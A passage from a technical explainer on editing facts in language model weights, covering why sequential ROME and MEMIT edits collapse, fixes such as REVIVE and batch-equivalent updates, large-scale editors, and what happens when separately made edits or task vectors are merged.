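| Sri Lanka is located to the south of Australia | Several tokens, at the start of the prompt | Perplexity almost unchanged |
| The capital of Germany is Paris | One token, in the middle of the prompt | Perplexity normal |
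| China is located on the continent of Antarctica | One token, at the start of the prompt | Perplexity about 50 times as high |

In the China edit, the denominator of ROME's formula was about a thousand times too small, and the change to the weights was about a thousand times too large.

The formula given earlier divides by $k^{\top}C^{-1}k$, which does not come close to zero for a key of ordinary size. However, ROME's original code used two different keys. To choose the direction of the change, it used $\bar{k}$, the key averaged over random texts placed before the subject. For the denominator, it also used $k$, the key from the bare prompt:

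$$\Delta = \frac{r\,(C^{-1}\bar{k})^{\top}}{(C^{-1}\bar{k})^{\top}k}$$

For most subjects the two keys are similar, so the mismatch does little harm. They are less similar for a one-token subject at the start of a prompt, because no text precedes it and GPT models represent the first position very differently from later ones. Suppose $C$ is the identity matrix, $\bar{k}$ is $(1, 0)$ and $k$ is $(0.001, 1)$. The denominator is then 0.001, so the code adds 1,000 times $r$ to the first column of the matrix. Any other key with a sizeable first entry now produces a very large output.

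Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (*Rebuilding ROME*) and Yang, Sun and colleagues (*The Fall of ROME*) independently found the mismatch in 2024. Both groups repaired it by using the averaged key throughout. When Benz and colleagues repeated the China edit with a repaired version, all their measurements returned to normal. A bug in the editor's source code had therefore caused this kind of collapse, and programmers could fix it with an ordinary patch.

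### Slow decline, then sudden failure

Corrections usually arrive over months or years, so a company would have to edit sequentially, applying each change to the previously edited model. *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) reports that the model typically loses earlier edits and general skills slowly at first, and then fails abruptly.

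In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used MEMIT to make 2,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA3, in 20 rounds of 100. Both the edits and the model's general language skills held up in the early rounds, deteriorated quickly after round 10, and had almost disappeared by round 20, so tests after 500 edits would have given little warning. Yang and colleagues, who built the QAEdit benchmark, likewise found that editors failed badly within 1,000 sequential edits.

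Standard tests of editing can miss the failure altogether. Anand ran five combinations of model and editor for 1,000 edits, using the settings published with each method. Three of them fell to about 25 percent on MMLU, which is what guessing among four options would achieve:

| Editor and model | MMLU after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.5% |
| Aggressive LoRA, Qwen2.5-7B | 61.0% |
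| AlphaEdit, Qwen2.5-7B | 27.5% |
| MEMIT, Mistral-7B | 24.25% |
| Aggressive LoRA, Mistral-7B | 21.25% |

Edit success stayed at 100 percent throughout, and specificity looked normal. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning, so only two of the three failures involved locate-and-edit methods. Anand used a smaller sample to estimate the table of old keys, which may have contributed to those two failures.

A ruined model can pass some editing tests because many only compare the probabilities of two answers. Even a model that writes nonsense gives one answer the higher probability, so it can score around 50 percent by chance. After 10,000 MEMIT edits to LLaMA3, Zhang and colleagues measured an efficacy of 62.3 percent on CounterFact, which compares two answers, but 0.08 percent on zsRE, where the model has to produce the answer. Chance also explains the scores of about 50 percent for 10,000 successive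 ROME edits in the original MEMIT experiments.

AlphaEdit was designed to protect stored knowledge, but how long that protection lasts varies greatly. In Anand's experiment, applying the same 1,000 edits in three different orders gave Qwen MMLU scores of 27.5, 24.5 and 51.75 percent. Larger batches seemed to help, with a score of 57.5 percent at 200 edits per batch and 22.75 percent at 50.

Results for LLaMA3 suggest that the number of separate weight changes may matter more than the number of facts edited. Liu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, applied one edit at a time and saw AlphaEdit decline sharply after 2,000 edits. Zhang and colleagues applied 100 at a time, and general abilities collapsed only after 8,000 edits, which took 80 weight changes.

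The results also depend on which facts are edited. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) made about 20,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama-3 in batches of 100. Efficacy was 86.1 percent on zsRE but 6.4 percent on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. In Mistral-7B, AlphaEdit scored zero on all four datasets tested.

### What repeated edits do to the weights

The clearest sign of collapse within the model is that the edited weights become enormous. Zhang and colleagues tracked the norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) of one edited matrix in GPT-J. The last column shows the norm for the same edits with REVIVE, a filter they designed.

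| CounterFact edits | Norm with MEMIT | Norm with MEMIT and REVIVE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105.5 | 105.5 |
| 2,000 | 5,590 | 153.6 |
| 6,000 | 13,012 | 159.3 |
| 10,000 | 20,947 | 163.5 |

MEMIT increased the norm almost 200-fold, but the sum of the absolute values of the entries grew only about sixfold. Most of the growth must therefore have been in a small share of the weights.

To explain why this ruins the model, Zhang and colleagues split each matrix into simple parts using the singular value decomposition:

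$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each part measures how much of the input lies in direction $v_i$, multiplies that amount by the number $\sigma_i$, and adds the result to the output in direction $u_i$. Parts with the largest $\sigma_i$ have the most influence. Their account is called spectral because the list of $\sigma_i$ values is the matrix's spectrum.

In the first experiment, LLaMA3's feed-forward matrices were rebuilt from only their largest parts. Keeping enough parts to cover 5 percent of the sum of all $\sigma_i$ preserved about 62.6 percent of the model's performance on four tests from GLUE. GLUE is a collection of language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

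Next, they added random changes of equal size to different groups of parts. Changes to the most influential groups sharply reduced performance, while changes to the least influential had little or no effect. Since all the changes were the same size, their direction must have made the difference.

Finally, they followed the influential directions through the 20 rounds of MEMIT edits. Individual directions gradually rotated, and by round 20 they were almost at right angles to where they had started. But the combined similarity of the influential parts to the originals stayed high until about round 15, then dropped sharply. The model's answers had begun to deteriorate after round 10, so the gradual rotation fits the timing of the failure better than the later drop in combined similarity.

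REVIVE follows directly from this account. It takes the weight change from any editor and expresses it as a combination of the original directions, with a coefficient $\alpha_{ij}$ for the part that reads from $v_j$ and writes to $u_i$. It then deletes every part that reads from or writes to one of the $n$ most influential directions:

$$\Delta_{\text{safe}} = \sum_{i>n}\sum_{j>n} \alpha_{ij}\, u_i v_j^{\top}$$

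AlphaEdit also removes parts of an update, but it chooses them using sampled keys. REVIVE chooses them using only the original weights, so it needs no sample of facts.

These are the results for LLaMA3 after 10,000 edits, in 100 rounds of 100:

| | CounterFact efficacy | CounterFact specificity | zsRE efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.0% | 89.7% | 35.7% |
| MEMIT | 62.3% | 48.1% | 0.1% |
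| MEMIT with REVIVE | 95.6% | 62.2% | 83.5% |

Models edited with REVIVE also kept an average of 86 percent of their performance on the language tests, and editing still worked after 20,000 CounterFact edits. But the filter protected neighbouring facts much less well. Across the five editors that Zhang and colleagues combined with REVIVE, LLaMA3's specificity fell from 89.7 percent to between 55 and 66 percent. The model had become much more likely to rank the edited answer above the correct one when asked about other subjects.

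REVIVE's filter also keeps the weights from growing, so its success does not prove that the influential directions are the cause of collapse. Shrinking MEMIT's changes to the size of REVIVE's, without choosing their direction, would help separate the two explanations. The experiment with equal-sized random changes supports the spectral explanation, but those changes were not edits.

### Making every step match the batch

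MEMIT can make 10,000 edits in one batch without collapsing the model, so the number of facts alone cannot explain collapse. Liu and colleagues showed that editing facts one at a time can produce exactly the same weights as editing them in a single batch, provided that two conditions on the keys and layers hold.

The derivation is short. After $j$ edits, the batch solution is $\Delta_j = B_jA_j^{-1}$. Here $A_j$ is the table of all keys, old and edited, and $B_j$ adds up the products $\lambda_1 r k^{\top}$ for the edits so far. A new edit with key $k$ and residual $r$ adds $\lambda_1 kk^{\top}$ to the first and $\lambda_1 rk^{\top}$ to the second, so

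$$\Delta_{j+1}A_{j+1} = \Delta_jA_j + \lambda_1 rk^{\top} = \Delta_j(A_{j+1} - \lambda_1 kk^{\top}) + \lambda_1 rk^{\top}$$

Multiplying by the inverse of $A_{j+1}$ gives the update:

$$\Delta_{j+1} = \Delta_j + \lambda_1(r - \Delta_jk)\,k^{\top}A_{j+1}^{-1}$$

The term $\Delta_jk$ is the change that earlier edits have already made to the layer's output for the new key. The editor measures the residual against the original weights, subtracts this change, and adds only the remainder.

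Older sequential methods omit the subtraction. A history-agnostic editor, such as MEMIT applied repeatedly, also omits the keys of past edits, while a history-regularized editor, such as AlphaEdit, includes them in the table.

The difference is easiest to see when the matrix is a single number. Suppose every key is 1, the old keys contribute 1 to the table, and every edit has a residual of 1. The total change should then be close to 1, no matter how many times the same edit is requested.

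| Edits | Total change, history-agnostic | History-regularized | Batch-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.02 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 50 | 4.20 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 8.79 | 1.00 |

The first editor adds a half every time. The second adds a half, then a third, then a quarter, so the total grows more slowly but never stops growing. The third also takes smaller steps, but adjusts them for what is already there. The first is like a team in which everyone who reads the bug report about `days_to_seconds` adds 1,800 to the result without checking whether a colleague has already done so.

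Liu and colleagues proved limits for the general case that grow in the same three ways:

| Kind of editor | Most that $t$ edits can add to the norm |
|---|---|
| History-agnostic | $\dfrac{C_r}{2\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}}\, t$ |
| History-regularized | $\dfrac{C_rC_k}{\alpha}\,(1+\log t)$ |
| Batch-equivalent | $\dfrac{C_rC_k}{\alpha}$ |

$C_k$ and $C_r$ are the maximum sizes of any key and any residual, and $\lambda_{\min}$ measures how much of the old keys lies in the direction they use least. $\alpha$ is a similar measure for the average key, whether old or edited. These are worst cases, and the one-number example was built to reach them. An editor that remeasured its residual before each edit would not keep adding a correction that had already worked.

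The proof requires keys and residuals to stay below a fixed size. The older methods may not meet this condition, because a damaged model may produce larger keys and residuals, which lead to larger weight changes. Liu and colleagues use this to explain why weights can explode near collapse despite the limits. The batch-equivalent editor avoids the problem because it computes every key and residual from a stored copy of the original weights.

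The other assumption is harder to meet. The last two limits require the edited keys to cover every direction in the key space. In LLaMA3, a key has 14,336 entries, so 10,000 keys cannot cover every direction, and the constant limit does not strictly apply to a run of that length. Without the assumption, the same kind of proof still gives a limit, but it grows with the square root of the number of edits.

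The measured norms rose slowly, by between 4 and 25 percent depending on the layer, from 1,000 to 10,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen3-8B. In one history-regularized version of MEMIT, the norms grew dramatically around 6,000 edits, just as performance collapsed. Liu and colleagues also added four filters, of the same general kind as REVIVE, to a version of AlphaEdit that did not account for past edits, but they delayed collapse by only a few hundred edits. REVIVE lasted much longer, but it was a different filter and its 10,000 edits took only 100 steps.

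### How well do batch-equivalent edits last?

The main results for Qwen3-8B used MEMIT's objective and made one CounterFact edit at a time:

| Edits | Success | Generalization | Specificity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 72.5% |
| 5,000 | 95.7% | 51.6% | 9.9% | 72.5% |
| 10,000 | 91.3% | 49.0% | 8.8% | 70.5% |

The model did not collapse. The small drop in MMLU may be noise. Every score is a multiple of half a percentage point, which suggests that the test had 200 questions, so a difference of two points would be four questions. On zsRE, success fell from 94.8 to 90.9 percent.

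A model can score very low on this specificity test without any edits, because the test counts an answer only if the original one is still the model's first choice, whereas the usual CounterFact test compares two candidates. In LLaMA3, methods that left the weights alone scored 21.6 percent, and a batch-equivalent version of AlphaEdit scored 20.8 percent after 10,000 edits, so it apparently did little harm by this measure. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 11.3 to 8.8 percent, a loss of more than a fifth, but the damage done by the first 1,000 edits is unknown because Liu and colleagues do not report a score for the unedited model.

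Rounding errors also accumulate in the fastest version of the method, which updates its inverse table and its weights at every step. That version completed 10,000 edits to LLaMA3 in about nine hours, compared with 16 for MEMIT, but its success in Qwen after 10,000 CounterFact edits was 81.2 percent. The version that scored 91.3 percent keeps running totals of $A$ and $B$ and recomputes the whole change from the original weights each time. A software team does something similar when it rebuilds a program from clean source code with all the approved patches instead of altering the running copy.

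The exact match with batch editing holds only if each layer has its own independent objective. In standard MEMIT, changing one layer alters the keys in the layers above it, so the stored totals become outdated and the match is no longer guaranteed. Liu and colleagues tested two ways of handling this in Qwen, and neither version collapsed. Success was 89.7 percent when they computed the target values from the original model and 93.8 percent when they computed them from the current model, compared with 92.1 percent for a true batch.

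### Half a million edits and more

UltraEdit and its successor StableEdit have gone much further. They do not search for a target value. Instead, they compute how the layer's output would have to move to make the new answer more likely, which Ma and colleagues call the value gradient. They then normalize this gradient $v$ using the average $m$ and the spread $\sigma$ of all the gradients so far:

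$$\tilde{v} = \frac{v - m}{\sigma}$$

Subtracting the average removes whatever the edits have in common. Suppose two edits have the gradients $(5, 1)$ and $(5, -1)$. Their average is $(5, 0)$, and subtracting it leaves $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$. The shared component of 5 isn't specific to either fact, but without the subtraction it would build up with every edit.

The editor then finds the smallest change that roughly produces the required movements:

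$$\Delta = \arg\min_{\Delta}\; \|\Delta H - V\|^2 + \lambda\|\Delta\|^2$$

$H$ holds the keys of the current batch, and $V$ holds the movements calculated from the normalized gradients. Unlike MEMIT's objective, this one has no term for old keys, so it protects existing knowledge only by keeping changes small. StableEdit adds a short warm-up to get reliable averages before the real edits begin. It also corrects for gradient entries that tend to rise and fall together.

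Ma and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each change has a limited average size and changes for unrelated facts become nearly perpendicular. After 5,000 equal-sized perpendicular steps, the weights would be only about 71 steps from the start, compared with 5,000 if every step went in the same direction. One of these assumptions is that the pattern of gradients settles down as editing continues. Their measurements were consistent with this, but the assumption itself depends partly on the edits being small and stable.

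In their experiments, edits also worked better when other edits had come before them, presumably because the averages had become more accurate. In an ordinary patch queue, earlier patches don't improve later ones in this way.

WikiBigEdit is a very long series of questions about real changes to Wikidata, and its creators also used it to compare editing with retrieval. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 100 edits per batch:

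| Editor and number of edits | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9% | 35.5% | 38.9% |
| UltraEdit, about 17,000 | 79.6% | 73.5% | 48.5% |
| StableEdit, about 17,000 | 81.2% | 76.0% | 45.2% |
| UltraEdit, 500,000 | 69.0% | 63.6% | 52.3% |
| StableEdit, 500,000 | 72.4% | 66.9% | 53.8% |

Both editors still worked after half a million edits, whereas MEMIT failed much earlier. StableEdit took about a tenth of a second per edit, compared with six seconds for AlphaEdit.

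The specificity scores rose above those of the unedited model, probably because the model had learned the dataset's style of answer, as with zsRE, so they do not show that old knowledge was preserved. The efficacy scores are also hard to interpret because an unedited model already scores about a quarter of the maximum, as often happens when tests use teacher forcing.

The longest runs, on a dataset called UltraEditBench, reached 2 million edits. They were scored on whether edits worked, carried over to reworded questions and left unrelated answers unchanged. The main test of general abilities used five GLUE tasks and stopped at 30,000 edits, when models edited with StableEdit, UltraEdit and RLEdit all still performed close to the original. The results at 2 million edits therefore don't show whether a model keeps its general abilities.

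One experiment casts doubt on the explanation for this stability. When Ma and colleagues removed normalization from StableEdit in Mistral-7B, efficacy dropped from 78.9 to 39.1 percent, which they describe as a collapse. But the unedited model also scored 39.1 percent, and the other scores were nearly the same as the unedited model's. The edits had become too weak to have an effect, and the model had not lost its abilities. Normalization made the edits strong enough to work in this test, but it remains unclear how much it also prevented damage.

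The edits may also be shallow. In the multiple-choice test described earlier, a model with 1,000 UltraEdit edits chose the new answer only slightly more often than an unedited model did. In StableEdit's own results, after about 20,000 edits to Mistral-7B, efficacy had risen by about 40 points, but accuracy on questions that required several steps of reasoning had risen by only about seven.

### What better update rules cannot repair

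Comparing batch editing with sequential editing measures how much of the damage comes from making edits in sequence. In Qwen3-8B, 10,000 CounterFact edits had a success rate of 91.3 percent whether they were made in a single batch or one at a time with an update rule equivalent to batch editing. The much larger losses in older sequential editors therefore came from their update rules, a fault that Liu and colleagues have shown how to repair. Changing weights does not inevitably cause the loss of memory and skills seen after a few thousand edits.

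Even batch editing succeeds less often as facts are added. With 2,000 edits, its success rate in Qwen was 97.6 percent, more than six points higher than with 10,000. A better sequential rule cannot recover this loss, because it is designed only to match batch editing. Recovering it would require a different objective, or more layers and weights to hold the new facts. The rule also cannot improve generalization, which was only 54.4 percent after the first 1,000 edits.

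It is also unclear whether batch-equivalent editing would prevent the subtler damage that Anand found in how edited models judge conflicting documents. That damage appeared in a model that had not collapsed. Liu and colleagues tested general language skills and measured the size of weight changes, but neither would reveal this kind of damage.

Finally, some facts change more than once. If Andrew Stanton moved from Pixar to one university and later to another, the batch solution would average the two answers, whereas an older editor that ignored earlier edits would favour the latest one. To keep the model equivalent to a batch solution, someone has to notice that the second edit replaces the first and remove the first from the running totals.

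## Can edits made separately be combined in one network?

Suppose one team corrects Robert Millikan's profession while another corrects a different fact in its own copy of the model. If the teams were patching source code, version-control software would compare both copies with the original and flag any line that both teams had changed. Because it compares text rather than meaning, it can miss a conflict. If one programmer renames `days_to_seconds` and another adds a call to the old name, the patches merge without a warning. But the merged program fails when it reaches that call, which alerts someone to the problem.

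Separate edits to a network can always be combined by adding their weight changes, because each change is a table of numbers with the same shape as the matrix it modifies. The resulting network will run even if the edits conflict. Checking for weights that both edits changed would not help detect conflicts, since one ROME edit can alter nearly every weight in a matrix.

### Two edits that cancel each other

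A layer with a single output is enough to show the problem. Suppose a positive output pushes the answer towards "physics" and a negative one pushes it towards "astronomy". Millikan's key is $k_1 = (1, 0)$, and the output for it should rise by 1. The model also wrongly calls the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon a physicist. Her key is $k_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$, and the output for it should fall by 1.

If $C$ is the identity matrix, ROME's update for a key of length 1 is the wanted change times the key. This gives $(1, 0)$ for Millikan and $(-0.8, -0.6)$ for Cannon.

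| How the teams combine the edits | Weight change | Millikan (wanted +1) | Cannon (wanted −1) | Norm of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan's edit alone | (1, 0) | +1 | +0.8 | 1 |
| Cannon's edit alone | (−0.8, −0.6) | −0.8 | −1 | 1 |
| Both, computed separately and added | (0.2, −0.6) | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Millikan first, then Cannon on the edited model | (−0.44, −1.08) | −0.44 | −1 | 1.2 |
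| Cannon first, then Millikan on the edited model | (1, −0.6) | +1 | +0.44 | 1.2 |
| Both, computed jointly | (1, −3) | +1 | −1 | 3.2 |

Each edit works perfectly alone, but when the two are added, each person gets only a fifth of the correction. The keys overlap by 0.8, so by the spread formula each edit also applies 80 percent of its change to the other person. The two changes are equal and opposite here, so they mostly cancel. If both outputs had to rise by 1 instead, the combined edits would raise each by 1.8.

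The teams could instead apply the edits one after the other and measure the second residual on the edited model. Whichever edit is applied last then works exactly but ruins the earlier one.

Computing the edits jointly satisfies both teams, but it takes a much larger change. A key such as $(0, 1)$, which belongs to neither person, now moves by −3. For two keys of length 1 with overlap $s$ and opposite wanted changes of 1, the norm of the joint change is

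$$\|\Delta\| = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1-s}}$$

It is 1.4 for perpendicular keys, 3.2 for an overlap of 0.8 and 10 for an overlap of 0.98. If the keys are identical, no weight change can satisfy both demands.

A joint solution also requires information that the finished weights do not contain. The batch-equivalent rule in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu et al.) stores this information as running totals of keys and residuals. In principle, two teams could add their totals, counting the old keys only once, and compute the joint change from the result. This would be like merging source files and rebuilding the program, whereas adding the weight changes is like merging two compiled programs.

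### Adding whole skills

Researchers have studied addition most closely for larger changes than a single fact. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, fine-tuned copies of one model on different tasks and subtracted the original weights $\theta_0$ from each result. They call the difference a task vector, and combine several by adding them to the original:

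$$\tau_t = \theta_t - \theta_0, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_0 + \lambda \sum_t \tau_t$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the change, and the researchers choose it by testing on held-out examples. Subtracting a task vector weakens the corresponding skill. For example, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model, which reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8 to 0.8 percent.

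Their main test of addition used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on eight image-recognition tasks such as identifying cars, handwritten digits and traffic signs. Adding two task vectors gave a model that kept, on average, 98.9 percent of the accuracy of two separately fine-tuned models. The best model with all eight vectors kept 91.2 percent. In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) used the same eight tasks and measured 76.5 percent for the smallest of three CLIP models and 88.8 percent for the largest.

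All the task vectors that Ilharco and colleagues combined came from copies of the same original model, much as merging in version control relies on a common ancestor. For four language tasks, they also searched 427 public fine-tuned versions of the T5 model and added to their own model whichever one helped most on held-back data. The average score rose only slightly, from 78.1 to 78.6.

### Redundant changes and opposite signs

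*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) attributes the losses to two kinds of interference. The first comes from redundant changes, because fine-tuning moves many weights that hardly matter for the task. Keeping only the largest 20 percent of the changes preserved performance. When several models are averaged, these small changes dilute a large one that another task needs. The second kind comes from opposite signs, when one task needs a weight to rise and another needs it to fall.

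Their method has three steps:

1. For each task vector, it keeps the largest 20 percent of the changes and sets the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, it adds up the remaining changes and takes the sign of the total.
3. It averages only the changes that have this sign.

Suppose three tasks change two weights as follows, and the changes of 0.02 and −0.01 fall outside the largest 20 percent:

| | Task A | Task B | Task C | Plain average | TIES-Merging |
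|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First weight | +0.90 | +0.02 | −0.01 | +0.30 | +0.90 |
| Second weight | +0.80 | −0.30 | −0.20 | +0.10 | +0.80 |

The merged network keeps both of task A's changes in full. Tasks B and C both needed the second weight to fall, but their changes to it are discarded because TIES-Merging uses the direction with the larger total change, regardless of how many tasks share it. The method resolves this conflict by formula, whereas a version-control system would have marked it for a person to resolve.

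The next table compares average scores. "Joint training" means fine-tuning one model on all the tasks together.

| Model and number of tasks | Separate models | Joint training | Added task vectors | TIES-Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0-3B, 11 language tasks | 71.4 | 73.1 | 63.9 | 66.4 |
| T5-Base, 7 language tasks | 82.8 | 83.6 | 73.2 | 73.9 |
| T5-Large, 7 language tasks | 88.8 | 88.1 | 73.3 | 76.9 |
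| CLIP ViT-B/32, 8 image tasks | 90.5 | 88.9 | 70.1 | 73.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 8 image tasks | 94.2 | 93.5 | 84.5 | 86.0 |

TIES-Merging scored higher than plain addition every time, but still 5 to 17 points below separate models. Joint training scored almost as well as separate models, so one network can handle all the tasks, and most of the loss must come from the merging. This matches the two-edit example, where a good joint solution exists but adding the edits does not produce it.

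Yadav and colleagues also took the signs from the jointly trained T0-3B model instead of choosing them by vote. The merged score rose from 66.4 to 72.0, close to the 73.1 from joint training, so wrong signs caused most of the merged model's shortfall. Getting the signs this way requires joint training, so it is not a practical fix.

Sign conflicts became more common as the number of merged models rose from 2 to 11. However, they would be a poor warning signal because they also appeared between models that different people had fine-tuned for the same task.

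Ilharco and colleagues found that average accuracy rose with each added task vector, while Yadav and colleagues found that it fell as more models were merged. The results differ because Ilharco and colleagues always averaged over all eight tasks, including those whose vectors had not yet been added, so each new vector improved a score that was already in the average. Yadav and colleagues scored only the merged tasks. With two tasks, both TIES-Merging and plain addition of task vectors lost almost no accuracy, but the losses grew with every further task, and they grew faster for plain addition.

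Simply adding separately made edits together still reduces accuracy in newer results. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that this method kept about 77 to 91 percent of single-task accuracy across several CLIP and T5 models.

### When do changes leave each other alone?

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues gave the condition for safe addition a name, weight disentanglement, and a definition. If $\mathcal{D}_i$ is the set of inputs that belong to task $i$, $\alpha_i$ is the strength of that task's vector, and $\theta_{\text{new}}$ stands for the combined weights, the model must satisfy

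$$f(x;\, \theta_{\text{new}}) = f(x;\, \theta_0 + \alpha_i\tau_i) \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{D}_i$$

The combined model has to respond to a photograph of a traffic sign as if only the traffic-sign vector had been added, and to a photograph that belongs to none of the tasks as the original model would. Two source code patches to unrelated functions are normally independent in this way.

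*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* measures how often adding another task's vector changes a model's answer. In CLIP, this error was small when the vectors were scaled down and grew when the scaling factor $\alpha$ rose above 1. A network with random weights did not keep tasks separate at all, so this separation comes from pretraining rather than from an engineer's design.

Separately trained edits combine better when each is made by fine-tuning a linear approximation of the network, a function linear in the weights that is accurate near their original values. "Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space" reports that this raised the share of single-task accuracy the combined model kept from 76.5 to 85.4 percent on the smallest CLIP model, and from 88.8 to 93.5 percent on the largest.

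Weight disentanglement describes successful addition without explaining why it happens, as Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) object in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*. They prove that it holds, under the same linear approximation, if each task depends on its own set of internal features and no two tasks share any. In that approximation, task $j$ leaves task $t$ alone when

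$$\tau_j^{\top}\, \nabla_\theta f(x; \theta_0) = 0 \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{D}_t$$

In the two-edit example, the gradient at Millikan's key is the key itself, so the condition becomes $k_2 \cdot k_1 = 0$. The edits can be added safely only if the keys are perpendicular.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks rarely use separate features. For instance, recognizing handwritten digits and reading speed-limit signs both require telling a 3 from an 8. Ilharco and colleagues had found that most task vectors were nearly perpendicular, but those for digits and traffic signs were more alike. They speculated that adding task vectors works because the vectors overlap little.

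The 2026 paper supports its theory with the weights of a CLIP model, where the angles between matrix columns cluster tightly around 90 degrees. This is weak evidence, because long vectors with random entries are also nearly perpendicular. The paper also proposes OrthoReg, a fine-tuning penalty that pushes the columns of each weight change towards right angles with each other, and reports consistent gains for several merging methods. However, the penalty only works while the task vectors are being trained, so it cannot fix a conflict between two finished ones.

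Facts about different people come close to meeting the condition. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2026) reports an average cosine similarity of about 0.04 between the keys of different subjects in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Cosine similarity is the overlap of two keys after both are scaled to length 1. If $C$ were the identity matrix, an edit to one subject would therefore pass about 4 percent of its change to another.

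Small leaks can still add up. If the wanted changes point in unrelated directions, the total leak grows roughly with the square root of the number of edits. At 4 percent per edit, 625 separately computed edits would disturb an unedited key by about as much as one full correction, since $0.04 \times \sqrt{625} = 1$. If the changes all pointed the same way, 25 edits would be enough. These figures are rough, because real keys vary and editors such as ROME and MEMIT use an estimated $C$ to limit the leak.

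### Several facts about one person

The condition fails completely when two edits concern the same subject, such as Millikan's profession and his birthplace, because they share a key but need different values. *MEMIT-Merge* (Dong, Shen and Xia, 2025) measured the effect with two sets of 100 false facts. In one set, every fact was about a person named John Smith. The other set used the same relations and answers, but each fact was about a different person.

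MEMIT's success on John Smith dropped sharply with just two edits in a batch and fell below 50 percent with ten. With different people, it barely changed up to 100. Here are the success rates for batches of 100:

| Model | MEMIT, 100 people | MEMIT, one person | MEMIT-Merge, one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 100% | 30% | 55% |
| GPT-J | 100% | 27% | 51% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 99% | 38% | 71% |
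| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 99% | 31% | 67% |

A form of fine-tuning that does not use keys scored about the same on both sets, which supports the explanation that the shared key causes the problem. The usual specificity test did not detect this problem. MEMIT scored 98 to 100 percent on specificity for the John Smith edits, compared with 82 to 93 percent for different people, because failed edits also have little effect on other facts.

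MEMIT-Merge searches for one value that produces all the new answers about a subject, each after its own prompt:

$$v = \arg\min_v \sum_j -\log P_v[o_j \mid s, r_j]$$

Here $s$ is the subject, and $r_j$ and $o_j$ are the relation and new answer of each fact. The edited layer then needs to return only one value for John Smith's key, and later layers pick out the answer that fits the question. The paper's abstract reports success above 90 percent where MEMIT's has dropped to about 50 percent, but these figures are for smaller batches. With 100 facts, MEMIT-Merge reached 51 to 71 percent, and only 32 to 44 percent on rewordings.

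Word order also matters. In "John Smith's father is", the model computes the key before it reaches the relation, so every fact about him gets the same key. In "The name of the father of John Smith is", the relation comes first and changes the key slightly. Dong and colleagues compared batches of edits and found that success rose with the average distance between keys. Someone editing several facts about one person could therefore gain a little by using sentences that put the name last.

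Edits computed with MEMIT-Merge often fail when a user asks for the fact in an instruction instead of starting the sentence used for the edit. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* explains this with two measurements on 200 samples in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers measured how much random noise they could add to an edit's value before the model stopped reliably giving the new answer. The limit was about 92.9 for a single fact but only 23.3 for a value that had to serve several facts about one subject. They also measured how far the edit's contribution to the layer's output moved when they turned the sentence into a question or instruction. It moved by 26.1 on average, more than the 23.3 limit for the joint value.

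The keys hardly changed between wordings, with cosine similarities of 0.88 to 0.92. Liu and colleagues say the update formula magnifies this small difference. The matrix $C^{-1}$ gives extra weight to directions that stored keys seldom use, and rewording a prompt can move the key in those directions. When they replaced $C$ with the identity matrix, the movement fell from 26.1 to 17.4. They argue that this replacement is safe because keys for different subjects are nearly perpendicular.

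The comparison between 26.1 and 23.3 is less exact than it looks. The tolerance comes from noise in random directions, whereas a rewording moves the output in a particular direction, which could be more or less harmful than noise of the same size. The results of their editor, RoSE, are more persuasive. It uses the identity matrix and searches for a value that works across several wordings of each fact. These are the success rates when the test questions were instructions:

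| Editor | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 22.4% |
| MEMIT | 50.5% | 35.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 63.8% | 34.3% |
| MEMIT-Merge | 75.5% | 75.1% |
| RoSE | 86.7% | 87.3% |

Specificity fell by one point or less compared with the unedited models. RoSE did much worse on facts about a character from long conversations, where it scored 21.9 in Qwen and 24.5 in Llama for word overlap with the right answer. These were still the best results of any editor in the comparison.

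RoSE needs all the facts about a subject at once, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. If one team corrects Millikan's profession in March and another corrects his birthplace in June, the second team has to retrieve the March correction and compute both again rather than just add its own.

### Compression, unlearning and the order of changes

Companies also change a model's weights to compress it so it can run on cheaper hardware, and they may try to remove dangerous knowledge (unlearning). In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) tested 417 combinations of editing, compression and unlearning, mainly on Llama-3 8B.

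They applied each pair of methods in both orders and measured order sensitivity as the difference between the two results. The table below gives MEMIT's edit success in each order, calculated from their published error and sensitivity scores. The edits came from zsRE, in batches of 50.

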